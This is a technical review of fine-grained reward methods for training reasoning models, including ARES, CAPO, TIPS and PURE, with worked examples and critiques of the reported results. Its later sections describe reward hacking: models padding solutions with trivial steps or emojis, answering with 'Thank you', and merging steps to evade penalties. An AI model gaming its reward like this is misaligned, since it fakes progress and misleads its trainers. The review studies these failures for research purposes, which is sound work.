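The paper's text gives the first gain as 2.79%, but the table shows a gain of 2.43 points, which is a relative increase of 2.83%. The 2.43 figure is consistent with the paper's headline average improvement of 2.5%, since the four gains in the table average 2.5 points.

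Some of these gains amount to only a few dozen questions. The ScienceQA test set has about 4,000 questions, so 0.83 points is about 33 more correct answers. The A-OKVQA test answers are hidden, so the team used the validation set of about 1,000 questions, where 2.35 points is about 24 more correct answers. The paper reports one figure for each model and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. ScienceQA also left little room for improvement, as people average 88.40% on it.

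Training details made a bigger difference on A-OKVQA than ARES did. Zhang and colleagues reported 50.57% for the smaller Multimodal-CoT model, but Byun and colleagues got 60.96% when they retrained it, before using any feedback from a teacher model. It was fair of them to compare ARES with the stronger version, but the gain of more than 10 points shows how sensitive these small models are to their training set-up.

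The gains look much larger when a model judges the rationales themselves. GPT-4o had to choose between the two rationales, which were presented in random order with the question and the correct answer. On ScienceQA, it chose the ARES rationale 69.76% of the time for the smaller student and 73.76% for the larger one. The rates on A-OKVQA were around 70%.

Length may account for part of this preference. Multimodal-CoT had learned to imitate the short, formulaic explanations in the dataset, while the ARES students often discussed every option. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Byun and colleagues report no win rates corrected for length. A rationale judged better can also still contain errors. In one of the paper's showcase examples, the ARES student correctly concludes that a rubber duck, a pair of rain boots and a lemon are all yellow, but describes the lemon as a "yellow-colored liquid".

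### How much came from the sentence scores

Byun and colleagues measured the smaller student's accuracy on ScienceQA after every stage:

| Stage | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal-CoT | 85.95% | |
| First reinforcement learning | 86.70% | +0.75 |
| First correction | 87.81% | +1.11 |
| Second reinforcement learning | 87.88% | +0.07 |
| Second correction | 88.38% | +0.50 |

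The two rounds of reinforcement learning added 0.82 of the 2.43 points, about a third, and the two corrections added the other 1.61. The second round of reinforcement learning gained only about three questions out of 4,000, which could easily be chance.

This split depends on the order of the stages. Reinforcement learning may have helped the corrections work, for instance by getting the student to write something where it used to leave a blank. Byun and colleagues argue that both stages are essential. They give examples in which the teacher corrects a rationale from the original model and the result still contains less information than what the ARES student writes. But they don't report the accuracy of a student trained on corrected rationales without reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the corrections alone would have done as well.

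### A different way of answering

Byun and colleagues also changed how the system picks its answers. In Multimodal-CoT, a separate full-sized model reads the written rationale and picks the answer. ARES replaces that model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model that writes rationales. The adapter has about a tenth as many weights as the model it replaces. It works from the rationale model's internal features and doesn't need a written rationale. In the published commands, the adapter's prompt format includes the question, the context and the options, but no rationale.

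This lets the smaller ARES student answer the ScienceQA test set in 8 minutes, compared with 99 minutes for Multimodal-CoT, 92 of which are for writing rationales. Writing out the reasoning for someone to read would add to the 8 minutes.

It also changes how to interpret the accuracy figures. Byun and colleagues say that the improved rationales led to more accurate answers, but the adapter doesn't take the rationales as input. Training on rationales may instead have improved the model's internal features, which would be a different benefit. The larger student's results on ScienceQA fit this reading. Its rationales had the higher win rate, but its accuracy rose by less than a point.

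A good explanation can help a model that reads it. *Learn to Explain* found that including the benchmark's own explanations in the input improved GPT-3's performance by 18.96%, though some of those explanations may give the answer away. Giving ARES's rationales to the original answering model would have tested directly whether they help.

The adapter also complicates the stage-by-stage results. Byun and colleagues don't report how well the adapter performs on the original rationale model. If they used it at every stage after the baseline, the first gain of 0.75 points includes the effects of both the switch to the adapter and the sentence rewards.

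### Comparisons that are missing

ARES starts from a criticism of rankings, but the study never trains a student on rankings. It has no student trained on one score per rationale either. The results therefore can't show that scoring sentences works better than the methods ARES is meant to improve on. Several explanations for the gains remain open, and each would need its own test:

| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that would test it |
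|---|---|
| A separate reward for each sentence | Haiku's sentence scores averaged into one reward per rationale |
| Scores instead of rankings | Haiku's preferences among the four rationales |
| The teacher's corrected text | Supervised fine-tuning on corrections, without reinforcement learning |
| The answer key | Haiku scoring without the correct answer |
| The new answering module | The adapter on the original rationale model |

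Averaging the scores would have needed no extra requests to the teacher for the first batch of rationales, since the researchers would already have those scores. Wu and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their toxicity experiment.

Both of the teacher's prompts include the answer key, which allows a cheap model to judge rationales for questions that it might get wrong by itself. But this means that the student benefits from the dataset's labels as well as from Haiku's ability to reason. A program could use the same labels to reward correct final answers at almost no cost, as in RLVR. Comparing the ARES student with one trained that way would show how much the teacher's scores add.

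Byun and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They say AI feedback is still not reliable enough for harder problems such as graduate-level mathematics. Some A-OKVQA questions also need facts that the picture doesn't contain, such as the correct pressure for a bicycle tyre or the meaning of the first two digits on an animal's identification tag. The answer key gives the teacher the right option but not the reason for it, so the teacher can still misjudge the reasoning. Access to a commercial model also costs money and comes with daily limits.

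### Related methods since 2024

No other group appears to have published a rerun of ARES. *ARES* (2026), short for automated rubric synthesis, is an unrelated method with the same name. It uses another model's judgements against a rubric, or list of criteria, as the reward for GRPO.

Two methods from 2026 have a model score the steps directly, and each refines a crude part of ARES. *FaithMed* (2026) trains models to search for medical evidence and reason from it. Its judge gives each step yes-or-no scores on specific criteria instead of a score on a general scale from 0 to 1. The criteria depend on what the step does, so a step that searches for evidence is judged differently from one that gives the final answer. The method then normalises the scores within a group of rollouts, so a step gets a positive advantage if it scores better than comparable steps, whereas ARES compares every sentence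 with a fixed neutral score of 0.5.

In *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), the student and the judge are copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model, but the judge also sees a human-written solution to the problem. That solution is the judge's only advantage, whereas ARES's teacher had a solution and was also a stronger model. The starting model failed all 64 attempts at each training problem, so a reward for correct answers alone would almost always be zero.

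In the version of ExpRL that rewards separate steps, the judge scores the solution so far at the end of each segment, on a scale from 1 to 5 that the method converts to 0 to 1. From the second segment on, the advantage is the change in that score:

Aₜ = sₜ − sₜ₋₁.

If the score rises from 0.25 to 0.50, the new segment gets +0.25. If the next segment is true but makes no progress, it gets 0, whereas the ARES prompt might give it a positive reward for being correct. A segment that spoils a promising solution gets a negative advantage. The drawback is that the judge must reread the growing solution for each segment.

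Xiang and colleagues also train a version in which the judge gives the whole rollout a single score. This is close to the comparison missing from ARES, because the whole-rollout and step versions use the same judge, reference solutions and problems. But only the whole-rollout version normalises its scores across a group of rollouts, so the comparison isn't an exact test of finer rewards.

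## Marking only the wrong steps, and how reliably models find them

In ARES, the teacher grades every sentence, so it has to decide whether a sound but unremarkable one deserves 0.7 or 0.9. In *CAPO* (credit assignment policy optimization), a modification of GRPO by Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), the judge only lists the wrong steps in the student's solution. Every other step keeps the reward that the final answer earned.

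### From a list of errors to a reward

The student writes 16 solutions to each maths problem. A program cuts each solution at its blank lines and numbers the pieces, so a step is usually a short paragraph or an equation. The judge is a general-purpose model with no special training. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judges the Qwen students, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct judges the Llama students, which have 1 and 3 billion. The judge receives the problem, a reference solution and the student's solution, and assesses all the steps in one request.

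The judge is prompted to check each step independently. A step is not wrong merely because it builds on an earlier wrong result. In the pencil problem, the judge should list only the faulty subtraction, not the division that follows it.

A model's critiques vary from one sample to the next, so the judge writes four for each solution and a voting rule combines them. An intersection vote keeps only the steps that all four critiques mark as wrong, while a majority vote keeps those that at least two mark as wrong.

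Each token then gets the reward

R = 2 × (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 1 × (1 if the token is in a wrong step, otherwise 0).

A mistake lowers the reward of its own tokens only. There are four possible cases:

| Final answer | Step | Reward with weights 2 and 1 | Reward with weights 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sound | +2 | +2 |
| Correct | Wrong | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Sound | 0 | 0 |
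| Wrong | Wrong | −1 | −2 |

If the final-answer and step rewards have equal weights, a mistake in a successful solution and a sound step in a failed one both get 0, so the update treats them the same. Weighting the final answer 2 and the steps 1 gives every token in a successful solution a higher reward than any token in a failed one.

CAPO normalises these rewards as GRPO does, but over all the tokens in the group. In the group of four pencil solutions with one success, suppose that every solution has four steps of equal length and that each failure contains one wrong step, which the judge finds.

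| Step | GRPO advantage | CAPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Any step of the correct solution | +1.73 | +1.62 |
| Sound step of a failed solution | −0.58 | −0.30 |
| Wrong step of a failed solution | −0.58 | −1.26 |

Sound steps in failed solutions still become less likely, though the penalty is about half as large. The change is bigger when all four solutions fail. GRPO then gives every token an advantage of zero, while CAPO gives the sound steps +0.58 and the wrong ones −1.73. The student can therefore learn from problems it never solves, provided the judge's list of wrong steps is right.

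The reward of +1 probably occurs less often than the table of cases suggests. Under the prompt, the judge marks wrong steps only if it has already called the solution incorrect. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is therefore not penalized unless the judge rejects it anyway. Xie and colleagues give an example from a puzzle about two players rolling twenty-sided dice. The solution rules out the number 1 for no good reason, counts the 19 remaining numbers, and still reports the correct answer of 20.

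Lucky answers like this can be common on hard problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 455 olympiad problems by Mahdavi and colleagues. They found that when OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, compared with 0% for DeepSeek-R1. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are little guide to newer ones, but CAPO's students were much weaker than either.

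### CAPO's results

Xie and colleagues compared CAPO with two versions of GRPO. One rewards only a correct final answer. The other adds a judge's verdict on the solution as a whole. The table gives mean accuracy on four maths benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 31.3% | 18.4% |
| GRPO with answer check | 31.2% | 21.6% |
| GRPO with answer check and outcome judge | 31.1% | 21.2% |
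| CAPO, one critique | 34.4% | 20.6% |
| CAPO, majority vote of four | 34.8% | 23.7% |

The formula for the outcome judge's reward uses the step judge's verdict, which implies that one model serves as both judges, although the paper never states this. If so, the comparison is between step-level and outcome-level feedback from the same teacher, a test that ARES lacked. Majority-vote CAPO beat the outcome judge by 3.7 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.5 on Llama-3-3B.

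It still doesn't isolate the effect of granularity, because a list of errors contains more information than a yes-or-no verdict, even without the locations. A verdict from a judge that can see the reference solution mostly repeats what the answer check has already established. Subtracting the share of wrong steps from the reward for the whole solution would have given the student the extra information without the locations of the errors.

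CAPO's lead on Qwen2.5-7B is also over a weak baseline. Plain GRPO finished where supervised fine-tuning had left the student, and on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model it finished lower, at 28.8% compared with 29.9%. The learning rate for reinforcement learning on the 7B student was 500 times lower than the rate for fine-tuning, which may explain why GRPO achieved so little.

About half of the 7B model's gain came from AIME 2024, a 30-question contest where the rise from 3.6% to 10.8% is about two more correct answers. The gains of 3.5 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on OlympiadBench are better evidence. Llama-3-3B's accuracy didn't change on MATH-500 and fell on AIME. Most of its improvement came from one contest, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 16.9% to 26.8%.

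The paper reports very small spreads over three runs, often 0.1 points or less on the maths mean. But Qwen2.5-7B with an intersection vote and reference solutions scored 33.7% in one table and 33.1% in another, although the configuration appears to be the same. Without the reference solutions, it scored 32.4%. The reference solutions therefore seem to have helped only slightly, which is surprising because Xie and colleagues give them as one of two reasons to trust the judge.

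The best voting rule differed between students. Intersection did best on the two smallest, while majority and union (which flags a step if it is on any of the four lists) did best on Qwen2.5-7B. Choosing the rule after seeing the benchmark scores overstates the method's benefit. But even with majority voting for every student, all four had higher average maths scores than with plain GRPO, by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

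### Penalties that are too heavy

Xie and colleagues tried four deductions for a wrong step on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student, keeping the reward for a correct answer at 2. The published maths means do not match the three benchmark scores beside them:

| Deduction for a wrong step | Published mean | Actual mean of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.4% | 29.3% |
| 1 | 25.9% | 30.2% |
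| 2 | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 23.2% | 26.2% |

A deduction of 1 works best either way, but it beats a deduction of 2 by only 0.7 points. A deduction of 5 is clearly harmful. During that run, the solutions grew longer and the average reward per token rose, while the accuracy of the final answers fell. The student had learned to write long, simple, correct steps, which earn more than wrong steps but bring the solution no closer to an answer.

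*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found a related problem in small models trained only on process rewards. Their long chains contained steps that looked plausible individually but contradicted each other. Models trained only on outcomes made more derivation and arithmetic errors, and models trained on a mixture of the two rewards made the fewest catastrophic errors.

### One critique, checked by hand

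Xie and colleagues include a full critique of one failed solution. The problem asks for the value of v that makes (−21 − √301)/10 a root of 5x² + 21x + v, and the answer is 7. The student makes two separate mistakes. It flips the sign of the middle term and later adds a fraction over 10 to a fraction over 100 as if they had the same denominator.

The judge marks six steps as wrong, but neither of the two mistakes is among them. None of the six contains a new error, so under the prompt's rule it should not have marked any of them. The judge then attempts a correction, but keeps the flipped sign and arrives at −81.2 − 4.2√301. With this critique alone, CAPO would have penalised those six steps but neither mistake.

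A single case can't establish an error rate, and the paper doesn't measure its judges against steps that people have labelled, so it is unclear how unusual the case is. A vote might have removed some of the false flags.

### Sentence labels from people

Everyday questions usually lack the reference solutions that often come with maths problems, so Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, hired people to label 93,322 sentences from answers to queries on Tencent's search engine. One annotator marked whether a sentence agreed with the supporting documents, and another marked whether it was true and gave a reason. The two labels can differ. For example, the claim that George Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949 seems to agree with a document saying the book came out that year, but he wrote it in 1948.

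The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model, called a thinking-supervised reward model (TRM), to judge each sentence in the same stages, first checking whether it agrees with the documents, then reasoning, then giving a verdict. About 12% of the sentences in the test set were wrong, and TRM's F1 score for detecting them was 0.34. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged sentences that are wrong and the share of wrong sentences that are flagged. If the two shares were equal, an F1 of 0.34 would mean that about two out of three flagged sentences were correct. A model that flagged every sentence would score 0.22, and a model trained on the same sentence labels without the intermediate reasoning scored 0.32.

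Ma and colleagues then used TRM to train a student, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with GRPO. A true answer can still be too short to be useful, so they also tried a second model that compares whole answers. GPT-4.1 counted the answers in which every sentence was correct:

| Reward | 94 hard search queries | 100 questions from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48 | 66 |
| Whole-answer preference | 53 | 76 |
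| TRM's sentence verdicts | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

Even unreliable verdicts can therefore help, probably because some errors average out over thousands of answers. On the hard queries, though, sentence verdicts alone added only two correct answers. TRM is the same size as the student, so its extra knowledge came from the annotators. The experiment didn't test combining TRM's verdicts into one score per answer, so we can't tell how much the sentence-level detail contributed.

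### Replacing the first wrong step

CAPO makes a wrong step less likely but does not show the student a better one. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), short for intervention training, supplies the better step without a stronger model. The student receives one of its own failed solutions and a reference solution written by a person. It compares them, identifies its first wrong step and writes a single replacement, called an intervention. The researchers discard any intervention that contains the final answer. They then use supervised fine-tuning to train the student on the correct steps before the error, followed by the intervention, and afterwards apply ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers.

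They focus on the first error because later ones often follow from it. The first error can come late in a long solution. When Gemini 2.5 Pro located the first errors in a set of failed solutions, more than 60% came after the 50th step.

To test the interventions, Yang and colleagues took 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. They had it continue from different points, 32 times for each problem:

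| Starting point | Correct continuations | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| After the wrong step | 0.071% | 29 |
| Just before the wrong step | 0.073% | 31 |
| After an intervention written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |
| After an intervention written with the reference solution | 1.56% | 80 |
| After an intervention by a 30-billion-parameter model with the reference solution | 2.87% | 101 |

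Deleting the wrong step made almost no difference. The student did not know what to write instead on these problems, so penalizing the wrong step would have done little. The table also helps distinguish two kinds of support a teacher can give. Access to the reference solution raised the success rate ninefold, and using the larger model then nearly doubled it.

After the full training, accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, was nearly 14% higher than the starting model's. The average gain on four benchmarks was nearly 10%. These gains provide little evidence about finer rewards, because the final reinforcement learning used only one reward per answer and the student received the step-level information as corrected text.

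### How well models find the first error

ProcessBench (2025) is a benchmark of maths solutions in which experts have labelled the earliest error, according to *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026). *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces the prompt, in which the judge sees a solution in numbered paragraphs and returns the number of the first paragraph with an error, or −1 if there is none. PRMBench (2025) is a finer-grained benchmark for models that score steps.

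Prompts differ on whether later steps that rely on a mistake also count as wrong. Under CAPO's rule, the pencil solution has one wrong step, while under other prompts the division and the final answer would also count. Asking only for the first error avoids this disagreement, because it is the same under both rules. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) turns the first-error question into a step reward. It offers the judge each step as an option, along with "no error", and asks twice with the options in opposite orders.

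ProcessBench's F1 score is different from the one that Ma and colleagues use. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: how often the judge finds the exact first error in a faulty solution, and how often it passes a sound one. A judge that manages 80% and 90% scores 84.7. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, report these scores:

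| Judge | School word problems (GSM8K) | Hard competition problems (OmniMath) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| PRM trained on human step labels, 7 billion parameters | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
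| PRM trained on sampled continuations, 7 billion parameters | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

Every judge does worse on harder problems, where a student most needs accurate feedback. The 72-billion-parameter model from *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which was trained partly on a stronger model's labels, scores about as well as the much newer general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

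The best score is from o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. Judging by its name, GPT-5.4-Instruct answered without extended reasoning, so the table probably understates how well current models do when they have time to check each step.

### Learning to find errors from final answers

TIPS (thinking-induced process supervision) is Fan and colleagues' method for training a judge. The judge reads a problem and a solution, reasons about them in writing, and then labels each step and the final answer as right or wrong. Its reward depends only on the final answer's label, and is 1 if that label is correct and 0 if not.

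The judge's step checks improve anyway, because checking the steps is a good way to judge the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a solution claims that 0 raised to a huge power is 1, confusing it with a positive number raised to the power 0. A judge that spots this mistake will also call the answer wrong and earn the reward. GRPO then makes all of the judge's text more likely, including the check that found the mistake.

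Fan and colleagues support this with a lower bound on how much the judge's written reasoning reveals about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R).

H measures uncertainty in bits. D is whether the answer is correct, R is the judge's internal representation before it starts reasoning, and Y is the set of true step labels. The first term is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, given R. The second depends on P_e, how often the judge's verdict is wrong, and the third is the uncertainty that would remain if the judge had the true step labels. For example, if the first term is 1 bit, P_e is 10% (which makes the second term 0.47 bits) and the remaining uncertainty is 0.1 bits, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits.

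The bound is at most 1 bit, because an answer is either right or wrong. Identifying one wrong step among ten equally likely ones takes about 3.3 bits. The theory therefore explains why the reasoning should contain some information about the steps, but experiments are needed to show whether a judge learns to locate errors.

That evidence is good for mathematics. Training on 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench and Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 63.8 to 77.7. When the Instruct model had to give its labels without reasoning first, it started at 47.5 and gained only 0.7 from training. Fan and colleagues also trained the Instruct model to solve problems instead of judging solutions. Its accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 53.3% to 55.8% but its ProcessBench score fell by a point, so a model that gets better at solving problems does not necessarily get better at judging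 solutions.

Two annotators checked 60 of the Instruct judge's critiques. The judge located the first error in 47 and also explained it correctly in 38, or 63%. On trajectories from AI agents, the best TIPS judge found the first error only 49% of the time. Agents often fail by leaving something out, in which case there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

Training can also make a judge worse at finding the error in a solution. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge's verdicts on the answer kept improving while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping once accuracy on answers levels off and the judge's responses start getting shorter.

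TIPS was used to choose the best of eight answers, but not to train a student. TIPS training improved the thinking model's ability to find errors by 25 points, but raised accuracy in choosing answers only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

### Why many flags fall on sound steps

A judge that classifies most steps correctly can still penalize many sound ones, because most steps are sound. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and a judge catches 90% of the wrong steps and falsely flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 2,000 steps, 100 are wrong and 1,900 are sound. The judge flags 90 wrong steps and 95 sound ones, so 51% of the penalties fall on sound steps.

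Voting should help a great deal if the critiques make independent mistakes. For four critiques by this judge, the results would be:

| Rule | Wrong steps flagged, of 100 | Sound steps flagged, of 1,900 | Share of flags on sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critique | 90 | 95 | 51% |
| Any of four | 100 | 352 | 78% |
| At least two of four | 100 | 27 | 21% |
| All four | 66 | 0 | 0% |

Real critiques are not independent, because the same model judges the same text each time and may repeatedly mark an unusual but valid step as wrong. On Qwen2.5-7B, using a majority vote of four critiques instead of a single critique raised CAPO's maths score by only 0.4 points. Using judges from different model families might make the errors less alike, but Xie and colleagues didn't try this.

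CAPO first asks whether the solution is correct at all, which also helps protect sound steps from misplaced penalties. Suppose that half of the 2,000 steps belong to failed solutions and that all 100 errors are among them. If the judge examines only the failed solutions, it still flags 90 wrong steps but only 45 sound ones, so the share of misplaced penalties falls from 51% to 33%. However, it then misses bad reasoning behind correct answers.

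A judge needs a much lower false-alarm rate for longer chains. If it wrongly flags about 1% of correct steps, it will pass about 90% of correct ten-step solutions. At the same rate, a 900-sentence chain with one mistake would receive about nine false flags and at most one correct flag.

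## From sentence scores to a training update, and how the scores are gamed

Even if a judge scores every sentence correctly, the training algorithm still has to convert those scores into changes in each sentence's probability. Most algorithms first turn the scores into *returns*. A sentence's return is its own reward plus all later rewards, since an early sentence may deserve credit for what it makes possible later.

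In the cinema example, answer B's sentences scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. ARES turns these scores into rewards of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.4. With a discount factor of 1, the returns are 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. The third sentence, the plan to add the two amounts, is sound, but its return is negative because the slip comes right after it.

Algorithms normally subtract a baseline, the return the student could expect at that point. Suppose the student nearly always writes the first three sentences this way and gets the final addition right three times in four. The last sentence scores 0.9 when the addition is right and 0.1 when it is wrong, so its expected reward is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2. The expected returns from the four sentences onward are then 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

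| Sentence of answer B | Reward | Return | Return minus baseline | One-step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult tickets | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Child tickets | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Plan to add the amounts | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Faulty addition | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

With the baseline, all four sentences get the same penalty, as they would in GRPO with one reward per answer. When the student adds correctly, all four get +0.2, so the credit for the sound sentences averages to zero only over many rollouts. Zhang writes that a baseline such as the mean return makes the updates less noisy but does not distinguish between actions.

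The last column gives one-step credit, which is the sentence's reward plus the expected return after the sentence, minus the expected return before it. This gives the right credit from a single rollout. Generalized advantage estimation, a method from Schulman and colleagues, has a setting λ that moves between the two columns. At λ = 0 it gives the one-step figures, and at λ = 1 it gives the full returns minus the baseline. At 0.95, a common choice, the sound third sentence still gets −0.57. A lower λ makes the credit depend more on the network that predicts the expected return. If that network put the expected return before the third sentence at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the one-step method would wrongly give the sentence −0.3.

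A shorter horizon also reduces misplaced blame. With a discount factor of 0.5, the third sentence's return is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. But a score ten sentences later then counts for only about a thousandth of its value, so a badly chosen equation that ruins the solution much later barely lowers the return of the sentence that introduced it. A discount factor of 0 rewards each sentence alone, which removes all blame for later mistakes but also all credit for later success. A true sentence that leads nowhere then gets the same reward as one the solution depends on.

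### The incentive to pad

A student trained on a sum of scores can earn more by writing more. Three sentences that each score 0.8 earn 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. A needless but true fourth sentence that scores 0.6 raises the total to 1.0. Taking the mean or the minimum removes this particular incentive but creates others:

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound sentences at 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
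| The same, plus a needless sentence at 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Only one of the three sentences | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Answer B, with the faulty addition | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.4 |
| Answer B, plus ten easy sentences at 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.33 | −0.4 |

If the reward is the mean of the sentence scores, the student can make up for a mistake by adding easy sentences. Answer B scores higher than the three sound sentences once ten easy sentences are added to it. The student can also raise its mean by leaving out a difficult step that the teacher would rate below the others. If the reward is the minimum score, padding can't raise it, but deleting a sentence can never lower it, so the safest solution is a very short one. The minimum is also the same for a solution with one bad mistake as for one with five equally bad mistakes, and if the teacher wrongly flags one sentence, that score can decide the reward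 for the whole solution.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, report a training run that was ruined when the model padded its solutions with extra steps. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-style problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another from a process reward model (PRM) after each step. The PRM scored each step from 0 to 1, and the team added up these scores without subtracting anything, so every extra step raised the total. The model learned to write tiny steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. One solution had a total reward of 146, although no step could earn more than 1.

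| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and raw step scores | 11.2% after one epoch |
| Correct answer and normalised step scores | 29.7% after two epochs, 12.4% after five |
| Correct answer and clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and score differences | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, clipping and differences | 31.4% |

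Gao and colleagues also built padded solutions by hand to test simple remedies. When they divided the rewards by the number of steps, a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough earned more than the correct solution without the repeats. A constant penalty for each step failed as well.

Their own remedies limit the total. *Clipping* subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.7, answer B's rewards become 0, 0, 0 and −0.6. A needless sentence scored 0.9 now gets 0, and one scored 0.6 gets −0.1. But if the algorithm adds up the rewards from each sentence to the end of the answer, all four sentences again have the same return, −0.6.

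The *difference* method, which the paper calls Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets no step reward because the answer check already covers it. Answer B's rewards become 0.1, 0, 0.8 and 0. When the algorithm adds up the rewards from each step onward, the differences cancel, so each step before the last has a return equal to its own score plus the shared answer reward. Answer B's returns are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, each plus the answer reward. The total can't exceed the first step's score plus the answer reward, however long the solution is.

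The remedies stopped the damage but added little accuracy. Using both remedies beat the answer reward alone by 0.9 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter student. On three 7-billion-parameter models, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +0.4 points when the models always chose the most likely next token, and was 1 to 2 points when they sampled. The step labels came from continuations by a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so a better judge might have improved accuracy more.

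### Taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the sum itself causes the gaming. Their method, PURE, trains the student to maximise the expected value of min(r₁, …, rₙ), where r₁ to rₙ are the step rewards. If w is the worst step, the return of step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

Steps before the worst one share its return because they led to it, while later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE multiplies each reward by a weight,

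rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T),

and then sums as usual. T controls how sharply the weights favour the lowest reward, and the experiments set it to 0.1. In answer B, the faulty addition gets 99.8% of the weight, so every sentence has a return of about −0.4. PURE thus blames the sound sentences before a mistake even more than a plain sum does. Its benefit is that the student can't make up for the mistake by adding good sentences.

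The paper illustrates the difference with a solution from training that has three introductory steps followed by six steps of faulty working. Under the sum, the introductory steps got advantages of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six working steps got negative ones. Repeated updates like this would teach the student to write introductions to problems without ever solving them. Under the minimum rule, all nine advantages were negative, and the first wrong step got the largest penalty.

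Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, a dataset of steps that people had marked as right or wrong, and used it to train three Qwen models. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Reward | Average on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | About 30% at step 80 |
| Step scores, minimum rule | 49.3% |
| Answer check on every problem | 48.3% |
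| Minimum rule, with answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The summed version collapsed after 25 training steps. The minimum rule reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as the answer check in about 30% as many training steps. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave the best average for all three models. For the model in the table, this mixture beat the full answer check by 5 points, but 4.5 of those points came from AMC 2023, a set of 40 questions. The paper reports each run's best saved checkpoint, so the figure for the minimum rule alone leaves out what happened after that checkpoint.

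At step 270 of that run, the step rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The student had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step from only the text up to that point, so it rated these replies as harmless openings. Every run that used only the PRM ended in reward hacking. A teacher that reads the whole solution before scoring, as in ARES, should at least detect that the solution is missing.

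A poor choice of baseline caused a different failure. The team subtracted the average reward per step in the other rollouts from the reward for every step, so a ten-step solution had the deduction applied ten times and a one-step solution only once. The student learned to write everything as one long step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to score. The team fixed this by calculating the baseline over tokens and dividing by a fixed maximum length.

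### Bonuses that can't be gamed

Reinforcement learning researchers met the padding problem long before language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point and collected the reward on each lap. A language model can similarly collect reward by adding needless sentences if each one gets a positive score.

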